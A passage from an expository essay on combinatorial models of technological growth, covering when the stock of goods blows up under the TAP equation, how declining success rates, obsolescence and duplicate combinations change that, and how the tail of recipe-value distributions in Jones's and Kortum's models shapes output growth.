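| 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 186 |
| 1 in a million | 20,000 | 300 |
| 1 in a billion | 20 million | 645 |
| 1 in a trillion | 20 billion | 990 |

Background growth shortens the wait for takeoff from longer than the age of the universe to less than a thousand years, because it raises the number of pairs until even a very low success rate yields many new goods. Growth from combinations equals background growth when the stock reaches 2g/p goods. The remaining wait is then ln(2)/g periods, or 35 years at 2% background growth.

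With background growth, a takeoff date can be estimated without knowing p precisely. A tenfold error in p shifts the date by about a century, whereas without background growth it changes the whole wait by a factor of ten. But the estimate now depends heavily on the background rate and on p staying constant while the stock of goods grows enormously. If the background rate is only 0.1% a year, a tenfold cut in p delays takeoff by about 2,300 years. In the last row of the table, combinations catch up with background growth only once there are 40 billion goods, and a pair would still have to be as likely to succeed then as when there were 100.

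### How much warning would there be?

With background growth, the approach to takeoff looks like ordinary exponential growth for a long time. How long depends on which combinations can succeed.

If only pairs can combine, the growth rate rises gradually. With 2% background growth, it reaches 2.2% about 120 years before blow-up, 3% about 55 years before and 4% about 35 years before. Someone with good records could notice the change decades in advance, although they might not know what it meant.

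When combinations of every size can succeed, there is much less warning before the explosion than when only pairs can. In the two-scale TAP model of Cortês and colleagues, single goods produce 1% growth per step and each combination has a one-in-a-million chance of success. With 10 goods, combinations raise the growth rate only to 1.01% per step. With 14 goods the rate is still only 1.12%, but the stock explodes about 25 steps later. A pair model with the same background and current growth rates would have about 225 steps left.

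The difference comes from how many combinations one more good adds. Going from 14 goods to 15 increases the number of pairs by about 15% in the pair model, but it doubles the number of combinations in the two-scale model, so each new good there roughly doubles the contribution of combinations to growth. Cortês and colleagues conclude that it is "essentially impossible" to predict the timing of such a blow-up until it is under way. This is true for an observer who looks only at the curve, but someone who knew the success rate could predict the date quite well, as Cortês and colleagues do with a simple estimate.

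Li and colleagues worked out how many observations it takes to tell an accelerating process from a steady one. In their test, ideas arrive at random, and the observer has to decide whether the arrival rate is constant or rises by a known percentage with each idea. If the rise is 1% per idea, the observer needs roughly 70 ideas to keep the chance of error at 5%. By then, about half the expected time to the explosion has passed. This is a best case, since the observer knows the starting rate and the size of the possible rise. If the rise could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of ideas guarantees a low error rate.

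### Takeoff "with probability one"

Koppl and colleagues claim that takeoff happens with probability one even if P is very low, and in their 2023 book they call the explosion "inevitable once the process began." ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025) also describes the explosion as guaranteed, with the probabilities affecting only how long it takes. On this view, the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause, such as English institutions or religion.

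The takeoff prediction requires the success probability, P, to stay fixed, or at least not to fall toward zero. Koppl and colleagues recognise that P varies in practice. Rulers and bandits who seize other people's goods discourage invention and so reduce P. But Koppl and colleagues argue that allowing for this would complicate the analysis without changing the basic story.

Whether takeoff is certain depends on how the success probability, P, varies. Without exits, halving P halves the speed of the whole process, so takeoff depends on the running total of P over time. In Steel and colleagues' example, this total has to reach 241.7 on average before the stock explodes. If P goes up and down but never drops below some positive minimum, the total grows without limit and takeoff is certain, as Koppl and colleagues say. But if P starts at 1 and falls by 1% a year, the total never exceeds about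 100, so the stock has practically no chance of exploding, even though P is always positive. An economy whose institutions kept getting worse could behave like this.

Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, raises the related objection that sufficiently bad institutions could push the success parameters to zero. Diamond argues that Koppl and colleagues rule out any role for inventors, entrepreneurs and governments by assuming fixed parameters, without presenting evidence that these groups don't matter. The running total supports part of this criticism because, even in the model's own terms, permanently doubling P halves the remaining wait. Institutions could therefore determine whether an industrial revolution comes in one millennium or several millennia later.

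The claim also holds only if there is no exit threshold. Koppl and colleagues say that their equation describes the increase in goods net of those that disappear, but the equation only ever adds goods. If a constant share of goods exits each period, the net change in a small stock can be negative, and the stock may then die out. Takeoff would still be certain if inventors who lost everything could always make simple tools from raw materials again, because they would have unlimited attempts and one would eventually succeed. But if each attempt has less than one chance in a quadrillion, success would take more than a quadrillion attempts on average.

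The claim also doesn't limit how long takeoff can take. Koppl and colleagues trace the process back to composite tools, such as blades with handles, which appeared about 300,000 years ago. Suppose there were 10 goods at that point, α is 0.01 and each period lasts one year. The expected wait for takeoff is then no more than 300,000 years only if P is at least about 0.0008. If P were 0.00001, takeoff would still have probability one, but the expected wait would be 24 million years.

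Even when takeoff is certain, the expected wait can be infinite. Li and colleagues proved this for their model when the strength of the feedback is uncertain and may be close to the level at which explosions stop. The same reasoning applies to p in the pair model. Suppose there are 100 goods and every value of p between 0 and 1 in 10,000 is equally likely. Takeoff is certain, and the median wait is 400 periods. But there is a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 2,000 periods, a 1% chance that it exceeds 20,000, and so on. These very long waits are likely enough to make the average infinite.

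Because the success rate, P, determines when takeoff occurs, a modeller can choose P to match the historical date. Koppl and colleagues set P at about 0.0006, and Diamond complains that they chose this value to fit the data, without independent evidence. If a given P puts takeoff 1,800 years after AD 1, doubling P would put it around AD 900 and halving it around AD 3600, with the other parameters unchanged. The timing of the Industrial Revolution therefore can't be used to test the model until someone measures how often combinations succeed.

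## What happens if successful combinations become rarer as goods accumulate?

The takeoff predictions so far assume that a pair of goods is as likely to succeed in an economy with a million goods as in one with a hundred. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Clancy calls the constant share of viable ideas a "buried assumption". The share could fall if ideas built from many other ideas are harder to combine. Ganguli gives another reason for a falling share in a 2026 working paper. As inventors spread out to claim new territory, their inventions become more valuable but harder for others to absorb. In the paper's calibrated model, the distance between inventors explains about 40% of the long-run fall in US research productivity. That productivity also depends on how valuable inventions are, so the figure doesn't measure how fast the success probability falls.

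### The decline exponent

Suppose the success probability for pairs starts at p0 and falls with the decline exponent θ:

p = p0 × (M/M0)^(−θ)

Multiplying this by the number of pairs, about M²/2, gives the growth of the stock:

dM/dt = (p0 × M0^θ / 2) × M^(2−θ)

Dividing by M gives the percentage growth rate, which is g0 × (M/M0)^(1−θ), where g0 = p0M0/2 is the initial rate. If θ is below 1, the number of pairs per good rises faster than the success probability falls, so growth speeds up and the stock becomes infinite at

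t* = 1/((1 − θ) × g0)

At θ = 1 the two effects cancel, and growth is exponential. When θ is above 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time, and the stock eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/(θ−1)).

With 100 goods and an initial success probability of 0.001, growth starts at 5% per period and blow-up comes after 20/(1 − θ) periods.

| θ | Blow-up | Stock at period 10 | Period 20 | Period 40 | Period 100 |
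|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | period 20 | 200 | infinite | – | – |
| 0.5 | period 40 | 178 | 400 | infinite | – |
| 0.9 | period 200 | 167 | 287 | 931 | 102,400 |
| 1 | never | 165 | 272 | 739 | 14,841 |
| 1.5 | never | 156 | 225 | 400 | 1,225 |
| 2 | never | 150 | 200 | 300 | 600 |

Growth can therefore still blow up when the success probability falls towards zero. At θ = 0.9, only about two pairs in a million succeed per period by period 100, yet growth has doubled to 10%. A success rate that falls by 1% every year can prevent takeoff because it keeps falling even when nobody invents anything, whereas here the probability falls only when the stock of goods grows.

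The rows for 0.9 and 1 would be hard to tell apart in real data. After 20 periods their growth rates are 5.6% and 5%, and their stocks differ by about 5%. Even a fairly precise estimate of θ might not show whether the model predicts steady growth or blow-up.

The number of partners a typical good has can help show which values of θ are plausible. With 100 goods, each good takes part in about 0.1 successful combinations per period. If θ is 0, a good combines successfully with a fixed share of all the others, as a new adhesive might with materials, so with 10,000 goods it takes part in about 10 combinations per period. If θ is 1, a good combines with a fixed number of others, and the figure stays at 0.1. A spare part for one model of tractor is closer to this case, because it will never have more than a few partners.

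With a fixed success probability, exits create a threshold that the stock of goods must pass to take off. If the decline exponent θ is above 1, exits create a ceiling instead, because the percentage growth from combination falls as the stock grows, until it equals the exit rate. In the example with 1% of goods exiting each period, the stock levels off at 2,500 goods if θ is 1.5 and at 500 if θ is 2.

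For combinations of more than two goods, the probability of success must fall faster to prevent blow-up. The number of triples grows as M³, so their success probability must fall at least as fast as M^(−2). For combinations of four, it must fall at least as fast as M^(−3), so doubling the stock of goods would have to make success at least eight times less likely.

### When combinations of every size count

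If combinations of every size can succeed, a success rate that falls only as a power of M, the stock of goods, cannot prevent runaway growth. In the version that Steel and colleagues analysed, the rate of invention is P × [(1 + α)^M − 1], where P is the overall success rate, and (1 + α)^M eventually outgrows any power of M. To prevent runaway growth, P would have to fall roughly exponentially with M. If α is 0.01, each additional good would have to make every combination about 1% less likely to succeed.

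The table shows two ways to keep growth steady at 1.7% per period, starting from 100 goods with P = 1 and α = 0.01. Either P falls while α stays the same, or α falls, so that each extra component lowers a combination's chance of success by more.

| Stock | P needed if α stays at 0.01 | Goods in an average new combination | α needed if P stays at 1 | Goods in an average new combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
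| 100 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 10 | 0.0029 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | about 10^−41 | 99 | 0.0005 | 5.2 |

An exponential fall in P is hard to believe because it applies to combinations of every size, so simple improvements to a single good would also become about 10^41 times less likely. The fixed α that makes such a fall necessary is hard to believe too, because the average new good would combine 99 existing goods when there are 10,000, and almost 10,000 when there are a million.

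The last two columns look much more like real invention. To keep growth exponential, α has to fall only about as fast as (log M)/M, a little more slowly than the stock rises. Products slowly get more complex as the economy grows. So the prediction that blow-up is almost unavoidable when all sizes count depends on the assumption that adding another component is as easy in a large economy as in a small one.

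### Goods that go out of date

Success can also become rarer because old goods stop being useful as components. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) weights each good by how useful it still is at its age, where age is again the number of newer goods. The sum of the weights is the effective stock of usable goods.

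In one version, usefulness falls as age^(−γ). If γ is 0.5, a good that 10,000 newer goods have followed is a tenth as useful as one that 100 have followed. For γ below 1, the weights add up to

effective stock = M^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

If each invention combines k goods, the rate of invention is proportional to the effective stock raised to the power k:

dM/dt ∝ M^(k(1−γ))

The stock becomes infinite in finite time if the exponent is above 1, which means that

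k > 1/(1 − γ)

Inventions that combine two goods therefore lead to blow-up only if γ is below 1/2. The limit is 2/3 for three goods and 3/4 for four. For pairs, ageing at rate γ has the same effect on growth as a decline exponent of 2γ, because both goods lose usefulness.

The formula fails when γ is 1 or higher, because it gives the newest goods infinite weight. Counting age from one instead of zero avoids the problem. The effective stock then grows only as the logarithm of M when γ is 1, and it levels off when γ is higher. Blow-up is impossible in both cases, whatever k is.

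In the other version, usefulness falls exponentially, as e^(−γ × age). For pairs this gives

dM/dt = μ × [(1 − e^(−γM))/γ]²

where μ is here the rate at which pairs of fully up-to-date goods succeed, not the exit rate. The expression in square brackets is close to M at first and later levels off at 1/γ, which is why growth starts out hyperbolic and ends up linear, at μ/γ² inventions per period. The same happens for larger k.

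Solé and colleagues work through a case with 5,000 initial inventions, in which γ is 2 in a million and the long-run rate is 200,000 inventions per period. At first the stock follows a hyperbola that would become infinite at period 250, but the actual stock in that period is only about 144,000. The growth rate starts at 0.4% per period, peaks at about 16% around period 262 and falls to 2.5% by period 300. The stock therefore takes off without becoming infinite, and the early data are little help in predicting where the takeoff will stop. Once growth has slowed, most inventions belong to what Solé and colleagues call a "black hole" of obsolete technology, which expands as fast as the total stock.

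Solé and colleagues also include improvements to single inventions in their model. Growth is then roughly exponential until there are enough inventions for combining pairs to matter. After that, the speed of ageing determines whether the curve nearly diverges or straightens out. They don't try to match the patent record, although they did fit patent data in their 2014 version.

Exponential ageing prevents blow-up only if every good goes out of date, but wheels and screws are thousands of years old and still appear in new products. Suppose that 1% of new inventions never age. In the example above, growth would become nearly linear as before, but the stock of ageless inventions would keep rising, and pairs among them would eventually outnumber all other pairs. The total stock would become infinite at around period 510, so the ageing of the other 99% would delay the blow-up by a few hundred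 periods but not prevent it.

### Testing each combination once

Cortês and colleagues found that removing repeated combinations from the TAP equation slowed growth only slightly. Their "differential" TAP equation does this by adding the current combinations to the original goods instead of to the current stock. But they apply it only where every combination succeeds. They point out that if some fail, one would have to track which goods inventors had actually made.

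Tracking is unnecessary if each combination gets exactly one test, as in Clancy's example. Takeoff is then no longer certain, even when nothing exits. If 1% of pairs are useful, the stock takes off from Clancy's 100 starting goods. Starting with 40, it rises to 48, 51 and 53 and then stalls at about 55. Starting with 50, it stalls at about 90. It takes off only if it starts with 51 or more.

The reason is that a new good can be paired once with each existing good. If there are fewer than 100 goods and 1% of pairs work, each new good leads to less than one further good on average, so the process can run out of new pairs that work. This can't happen when p is the chance that a pair succeeds in each period, because failed pairs can be retried forever. The claim that any positive success rate is enough for takeoff therefore depends on unlimited retries. Inventors do return to old failures when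 materials or engines improve, but they don't retry every failed pair every year, so actual invention probably falls between one try per pair and unlimited retries.

In *The phase transition in random catalytic sets* (2005), Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner found the same kind of threshold in a model with a fixed list of possible products. Random rules determine which pairs make which product. Each pair counts only once, and making a product that already exists adds nothing. Suppose there are 10,000 possible products and, on average, five pairs can make each one. If 400 products exist at the start, their equation predicts that the number will level off at about 540. If 600 exist, it predicts growth until nearly all the possible products exist. If there are too few productive pairs, this sudden jump in the final number disappears, and the final number rises smoothly with the number at the start.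 *Studies in the physics of evolution* (2007) extends this kind of model from pairs to combinations of any given number of elements.

Two different pairs of goods can also make the same product. In Hanel and colleagues' model, such duplicates slow growth more and more as the list of possible products fills up, and the stock can never exceed the length of that list. In general, whether duplicates matter depends on how many products are possible.

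### A world made of strings

In *Super-Exponential Growth in Models of a Binary String World*, Villani and Serra (2023) tested the effect of duplicates with a computer model in which every object is a string of the letters A and B. The program makes strings by joining two existing ones or cutting one in two. Different operations can produce the same string. For example, joining B and BA gives BBA, and so does cutting ABBA after the first letter. The program counts a string only if it has not appeared before.

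The simulation started with all 14 strings of up to three letters. It carried out one randomly chosen operation at a time, with shorter intervals between operations as more became possible. Villani and Serra compared the result with a version of the TAP equation limited to one or two parents:

dM/dt = P × (2α₁M + α₂M²)

The factor of 2 appears because each cut makes two strings. The pair term is not halved, because AB and BA are different strings and a string can also join to itself. The equation is the pair model with background growth, so it blows up in finite time. With suitable values of α₁ and α₂, it fit the simulation closely, while exponential curves fit only parts of it.

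Villani and Serra also propose a test to distinguish the two kinds of growth, based on the quantity

y = M/(2α₁ + α₂M)

They reason that y should rise exponentially if the stock follows their equation, and level off if the stock grows exponentially. y showed no sign of levelling off. The test is delicate because y can never exceed 1/α₂ under either kind of growth, and with their values it started within 0.02% of that limit. But in such a narrow range, y is almost exactly a constant minus a multiple of 1/M. They report that y looks nearly like a straight line, so 1/M must have fallen almost linearly, as the pair model predicts. Under exponential growth, 1/M would have fallen more and more slowly.

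Duplicates have little effect here because there are so many possible strings. The 14 starting strings can join in 196 ways, which produce 124 different strings, 112 of them new. A string of 20 letters can come from at most 19 different joins, so duplicates can't outpace the growth in the number of pairs unless strings become extremely long.

In another variant, the program was more likely to choose strings it had made more often, up to a limit of ten copies. More of its operations then produced strings that already existed, but the number of different strings still accelerated in the same way. When joining or cutting used up the original strings, as in a chemical reaction, the number of different strings rose and then levelled off. Technology is closer to the versions that don't use up strings, since building an airplane doesn't use up the idea of a glider.

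The string world is a good test of duplicates but a poor test of the success probability, because any two strings can join and the result never has to be useful. Villani and Serra in effect built in a nearly constant success rate, so their result doesn't show that θ is below 1 for real inventions.

### Goods that differ in how readily they combine

The analysis so far has treated all goods of the same age as equally good components, but electric motors go into far more products than corkscrews do. If each good has its own readiness to combine, and a pair succeeds with a probability equal to the product of the two readiness values, the number of successes depends on the sum of readiness over all goods. The current rate of invention therefore depends on average readiness and hardly at all on the spread around it.

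Future growth depends on how readily the new goods combine. Suppose that 10 goods out of 100 are versatile, that any two of them succeed with probability 0.1 per period, and that the other 90 never combine with anything. The 45 versatile pairs produce 4.5 new goods in the first period, almost the same as in the example where every pair succeeds with probability 0.001. What happens next could be very different:

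| New goods | Result |
|---|---|
| One in ten is versatile, as at the start | blow-up after about 20 periods |
| All are versatile, like their parents | blow-up after about 2 periods |
| None are versatile | 4.5 new goods per period forever |

Growth can also blow up when average readiness falls. If goods combine in pairs, the readiness of new goods must fall more slowly than 1/√M, where M is the number of goods. The 10,000th good must be more than a tenth as ready to combine as the 100th, and the same must be true for each later hundredfold increase in M. The condition is the same as for power-law ageing, but here each good's readiness is fixed when it first appears instead of declining with age.

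In Bellina and colleagues' model of US patents, the components are the patent office's technology codes. Each patent combines some of these codes but doesn't create a new one. The number of patents then rises exponentially with the number of codes. If codes are added at a steady rate, patents grow exponentially over time, and the model doesn't need ageing to prevent a blow-up.

A single very versatile good can sustain exponential growth. If one good combines successfully with 5% of all the others each period, the stock grows by 5% per period even if no other pair ever succeeds. Blow-up requires the number of such goods to keep growing too, but slow growth is enough. If their number rises as M^0.1, where M is the stock of goods, the result is the same as with a decline exponent of 0.9, even though a tenfold increase in the stock brings only 26% more of them.

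In *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?*, Kim and Sönmez (2026) studied a chemical version of this problem, asking when random catalysts produce a self-sustaining network. Such a network can make all its own ingredients from a basic food supply and has a catalyst for each reaction. In their model, each molecule has its own level of catalytic activity, and an overall parameter scales the activity of all molecules together. If the distribution of activity has a finite average, the overall parameter determines whether a network forms. If the average is infinite, because extremely active molecules are common enough to dominate any sample, a network can become almost certain even as the overall parameter falls to zero, and a single molecule is sometimes enough to produce it.

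The analogy with technology is limited. Kim and Sönmez asked whether a network exists, not how fast it grows. In a growth model, even the most versatile good can combine successfully with at most all the others, so it can add at most one new good per existing good each period. A few exceptional goods could therefore start a takeoff that average success rates would not predict, but they couldn't by themselves make the stock infinite.

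It would be hard to measure a good's versatility by counting the later inventions that descend from it. In one run of a simulation by Steel and colleagues, where all goods are equally likely to combine, the number of descendants per good still roughly followed a power law with a slope of about −1.2, so a few goods had many descendants and most had few. Goods that arrive early have more time to leave descendants, and each descendant can leave more of its own, so a similar pattern in real inventions would not show that some of them combine more readily than others.

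## How does the spread of value across combinations affect output?

The blow-ups described so far are in the number of goods, M. The effect on output depends on how people benefit from new goods. If they benefit from having more kinds of goods, output generally goes to infinity along with M. If they benefit only when a new good is better than the one they already use, the result depends on how common very valuable combinations are.

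### More variety

Koppl and colleagues make output proportional to the number of goods, M, when capital and labour are fixed. In their full model, people save a quarter of output, so capital also grows. If capital keeps pace with output and has an exponent of one third, as they assume, output per person eventually rises as M^1.5. Doubling the number of goods then multiplies output per person by about 2.8.

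The gain is smaller if goods are close substitutes. Economists often combine products into total output with a formula that includes an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between products when prices change. If V equally good products share a fixed workforce, the formula makes output proportional to V^(1/(σ−1)). Output is then proportional to V if σ is 2, but if σ is 5, multiplying V by ten raises output by only 78%. Close substitution doesn't prevent blow-up, because any positive power of M becomes infinite when M does.

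Steel and colleagues mention an "economic complexity index" from 2009, which rates countries on the variety and sophistication of their products and predicts growth in income per person fairly well. Because the index mixes variety with sophistication, it can't show which of them raises income.

### The best of K recipes

Jones uses the same substitution formula but keeps the number of products fixed, so output per worker rises only when someone finds a better recipe for a product. A recipe combines existing goods, which Jones calls ingredients. Each recipe's productivity is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and people use only the best recipe for each product.

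Let K be the number of recipes that researchers have evaluated (in this section K does not stand for capital). Let F̄(x) be the chance that a recipe is better than x, and let Z be the productivity of the best recipe so far. Then F̄(Z) is the chance that the next recipe beats the current best. Jones proves a theorem about this chance in four steps:

1. The best of K recipes is no better than x only if all K are no better than x. This has probability (1 − F̄(x))^K.
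2. Choose x so that F̄(x) = m/K, for some fixed number m. The probability becomes (1 − m/K)^K.
3. Because F̄ falls as x rises, "Z is at most x" means the same as "K × F̄(Z) is at least m".
4. As K grows, (1 − m/K)^K approaches e^(−m).

As the number of recipes K grows, K × F̄(Z) approaches an exponential distribution with an average of 1, where F̄(Z) is the chance that a new recipe beats the best so far, Z. After a thousand recipes, that chance is about one in a thousand, and after a million, about one in a million. It varies with luck, but exceeds three times its average in only about 5% of cases. The theorem holds for any continuous distribution, with or without a maximum. Jones compares the result to temperature records. If the climate isn't changing, the chance that today is the hottest of K days is 1/K.

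The number of improvements doesn't depend on the distribution either. The first recipe is always the best so far, the second has a 1/2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. As Kortum (1994) points out in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, these chances add up to about ln K + 0.58 for K recipes. A million recipes therefore bring about 14 improvements on average. The distribution does affect the size of each improvement. The typical best productivity after K recipes is the value Z that one recipe in K exceeds, found by solving F̄(Z) = 1/K.

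### Exponentially many recipes and a Pareto tail

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, set out to explain why US research employment had risen sharply over forty years while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly steady. In Kortum's model, researchers draw techniques from a Pareto distribution:

F̄(x) = x^(−b)

A higher b means a thinner tail. Setting F̄(Z) equal to 1/K gives Z = K^(1/b), so if the number of recipes grows at rate g, productivity grows at g/b. With b = 5 and 5% more recipes each year, productivity grows by 1% a year. Improvements become rarer relative to the number of attempts, but their average size stays the same. The lecture note *Innovation as a search process* derives this average as 1/(b − 1), or 25% when b is 5.

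Kortum's 1994 version shows that the percentage improvement is independent of the current best only under a Pareto distribution. This independence requires F̄(xy) = F̄(x) × F̄(y), which only power functions satisfy. If the tail is exponential, exponentially many recipes give only linear growth.

Kortum also reports that econometric estimates of 1/b were generally below 0.1. On those estimates, doubling all past research raises productivity by at most 7%.

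Jones was uncomfortable with having to assume a Pareto distribution. Economists usually explain Pareto distributions, such as those of city sizes and incomes, as a result of exponential growth. Explaining growth by assuming a Pareto distribution therefore raises what Jones calls a "chicken and egg" problem.

### Combinatorially many recipes and a thin tail

Jones's alternative is to let the number of recipes grow much faster. If researchers have evaluated every combination of N goods, then K = 2^N. Here N is the number of goods whose recipes researchers have evaluated, which equals M, the stock of goods, only if evaluation keeps up with invention. With an exponential tail, F̄(x) = e^(−x), the typical best recipe is

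Z = ln(2^N) ≈ 0.69 × N

Each extra good doubles the number of recipes and adds the same amount, 0.69, to the productivity of the best one. If the number of goods grows by 2% a year, so does productivity. Improvements get smaller in percentage terms, but they arrive more often. Jones cites rising patent counts as evidence for this version over Kortum's.

The result extends to the Weibull distribution, whose tail is F̄(x) = e^(−x^c). The typical best is then (0.69N)^(1/c), and productivity grows at 1/c times the growth rate of N. The tail of a normal distribution behaves like a Weibull tail with c = 2, so productivity grows half as fast as N. The elasticity of a tail is the percentage by which F̄(x) falls when x rises by 1%. More generally, Jones proves that combinatorial growth in recipes leads to steady exponential growth exactly when this elasticity is eventually proportional to a positive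 power of x. The elasticity is c × x^c for a Weibull tail and constant for a Pareto tail.

The next table shows the typical best productivity for several distributions. N doubles from each row to the next, so if N grows exponentially, the time between rows is constant. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| N | Recipes (2^N) | Uniform from 0 to 10 | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto, b = 5 |
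|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.99 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 22 | 4 |
| 20 | about 10^6 | 10.0 | 4.8 | 13.9 | 117 | 16 |
| 40 | about 10^12 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 27.7 | 1,150 | 256 |
| 80 | about 10^24 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 55.5 | 27,000 | 65,536 |
| 160 | about 10^48 | 10.0 | 14.6 | 110.9 | 2.3 million | 4.3 billion |

Productivity doubles in every row with an exponential tail, but with a Pareto tail it squares, which is double-exponential growth. Growth also accelerates with a lognormal distribution, even though its tail is thinner than that of any Pareto distribution. In that case, productivity rises fivefold between the first two rows and 84-fold between the last two.

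A lognormal variable is one whose logarithm follows a normal distribution. A recipe's productivity would be roughly normal if many independent contributions from its ingredients added up, and roughly lognormal if they multiplied. Jones's steady growth therefore depends on whether these contributions add or multiply, which nobody has measured.

### How the tail and the number of recipes interact

| Growth in recipes evaluated | Bounded tail | Exponential tail | Pareto tail |
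|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | no long-run growth | linear growth | exponential growth (Kortum) |
| Combinatorial (2^N, with N growing exponentially) | no long-run growth | exponential growth (Jones) | double-exponential growth |
| Hyperbolic (1/(t* − t)) | reaches the maximum at t* | infinite at t*, as log(1/(t* − t)) | infinite at t*, as 1/(t* − t)^(1/b) |

The middle row shows that the same number of recipes can lead to stagnation, steady growth or ever faster growth. A bounded tail eventually leads to stagnation, but if the best possible recipe is a million times as productive as today's, output can grow a great deal first.

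The typical quality of the best recipe among a finite number is always finite. So if output depends only on quality, it can become infinite at a finite date only if the number of recipes does too.

### When goods explode and output doesn't

In the earlier example, 100 goods combine in pairs and the stock becomes infinite at period 200. Suppose people learn the productivity of every pair as soon as both goods exist, and productivity has an exponential tail. By period 199.99 the number of goods has risen 20,000-fold, to 2 million, but the best of the 2 trillion pairs is only about 3.3 times as productive as the best of the first 4,950. Output does become infinite at t*, but if each period is a year, a tenfold improvement comes only about 0.15 microseconds earlier, so nobody would notice an explosion.

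The same explosive growth in the number of goods can raise living standards by very different amounts. With a Pareto tail and b = 5, the best pair would be about 53 times as productive by period 199.99. If output were proportional to variety, it would be 20,000 times as high.

With a Pareto tail, steady growth in N can instead make productivity growth accelerate. If N grows by 2% a year, researchers evaluate combinations of every size, and b = 5, productivity would grow at about 28% a year once there are 100 goods, and this rate would double every 35 years. Even with b = 10, the initial rate would be about 14%. Modern economies have far more than 100 goods and grow much more slowly, so if N has been growing at roughly 2% a year, either the tail is thinner or people draw on far fewer than 2^N independent recipes.

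For output growth to accelerate when growth in the number of goods does not, the distribution of value must have a thicker tail than those that give Jones's result, and recipes must keep getting larger. If only pairs can combine, there are about N²/2 recipes, and a Pareto tail with exponent b gives ordinary exponential growth in output, at 2/b times the growth rate of N.

### Chicken ice cream and the size of recipes

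The long-run growth rate can stay the same even if most combinations are, as Akerlof objected, like chicken ice cream. If only one recipe in a million is worth considering, and the productivity of those recipes has an exponential tail, the typical best productivity is lower by ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. Adding 20 more goods makes up for this, because it multiplies the number of recipes by about a million.

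In Jones's model, the long-run growth rate stays the same if the share of worthwhile recipes falls only as a power of N, the number of goods. Growth stops if the share halves with every new good, since the number of worthwhile recipes then stays constant. A lower success probability mostly shifts the level of productivity in this model, whereas it could delay takeoff by millennia in the models of earlier sections.

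This robustness comes from very large recipes. When every combination is allowed, the average recipe contains half of all the goods that researchers have evaluated. Koppl and colleagues limit recipes to four goods, so N goods yield only about N⁴/24 recipes. If recipe values have an exponential tail, the best of these is typically worth roughly 4 × ln N. If N grows exponentially, productivity grows linearly and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

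Steady growth with a thin tail therefore requires recipes to keep getting larger. If the largest workable recipe contains √N goods, productivity eventually grows half as fast as N. Jones mentions chip-making machines that combine inputs from 5,000 suppliers, but one complex product doesn't show that recipe size grows exponentially across the economy.

### Recipes that share ingredients

Jones assumes that each recipe's productivity is independent of every other's. Two recipes chosen at random from the same N goods will match, on average, on half of the goods, with both including a good or both leaving it out. Many other pairs are nearly identical, like two soups that differ by a pinch of salt, and their productivities are probably similar.

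Some similarity between recipes makes little difference. Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019), in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, explain that if correlations fade quickly, one can divide the draws into blocks that are nearly independent of each other. The best draw then behaves like the best of a smaller number of independent draws. If recipes came in blocks of a thousand near-copies and productivity had an exponential tail, the best productivity would be lower by at most 6.9 and its long-run growth rate would be unchanged. Jones appeals to results of this kind but leaves correlation for later work.

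Majumdar and colleagues report that there is no general theory for strong correlations. In an extreme case, a recipe is only as good as its best ingredient. The 2^N recipes then have at most N different productivities, and an exponential tail gives linear rather than exponential growth. Jones's result holds only if the number of effectively independent recipes grows exponentially with N.

Evidence from medicine suggests that a combination's value depends partly on its ingredients. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng 2025) breaks anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the chemical building blocks that govern a drug's properties. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with a new functional group brought a larger stock market response and more patent citations than new combinations of old groups. This doesn't show how strongly the values of similar drugs are correlated.

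### Does only the best recipe count?

If people benefited from every recipe, a thin tail would no longer limit output growth. Under an exponential tail, the total productivity of all recipes is roughly proportional to their number, 2^N, and so grows double-exponentially even though the productivity of the best recipe grows only exponentially. Jones's assumption that only the best recipe counts fits steelmaking, where one method can replace another, but fits music and food less well because people want more than one song or dish.

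The distinction matters less when the tail is thick enough, because a few recipes then account for most of the total. *Economy of scales in R&D with block-busters* considers sales per product that follow a power law with an exponent b below 1. Average sales per product rise with the number of products, K, because a larger portfolio is more likely to contain a very large success. Total sales and the sales of the best product both grow as K^(1/b).

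Data on the value of innovations don't establish which tail is right. According to *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007), the returns on new drugs fit a power law with an exponent of about 2/3. But in a sample of about 800 high-value patents, a lognormal distribution fits best, and a power law clearly doesn't fit the whole sample. The extreme tail is hard to estimate because it contains so few cases. These figures also measure returns to the owners of successful innovations, which depend on market size and patent protection, so they are a poor guide to the productivity of all possible recipes. Kortum's estimates for productivity imply an exponent above 10, and so a far thinner tail.

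Thin tails also create a problem for Jones's model. With an exponential tail, the average gap between the best and second-best recipes stays constant while the best keeps improving, so the gap shrinks relative to the best, from about 14% after a thousand recipes to less than 4% after a trillion. If inventors can charge only for their advantage over the next-best recipe, their profit margins shrink towards zero and research becomes less attractive. Jones acknowledges that growth would then slow. He avoids this by assuming that a fixed share of people do research, and shows that a planner who maximised welfare would also choose to sustain growth. In Kortum's model the percentage gap doesn't shrink, so the problem doesn't arise.

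### Why would N grow exponentially?

In Jones's model, the number of goods that researchers have evaluated grows according to

dN/dt = a × R^λ × N^φ

where R is the number of researchers, a and λ are positive constants, and φ is less than 1. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. A positive φ means that past discoveries make further evaluation easier, and a negative φ means that they make it harder. If the number of researchers grows with the population at a rate n, N eventually grows at

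λn/(1 − φ)

With population growth of 1%, λ = 1 and φ = 0, N grows by 1% a year. If φ is 0.5, it grows by 2%.

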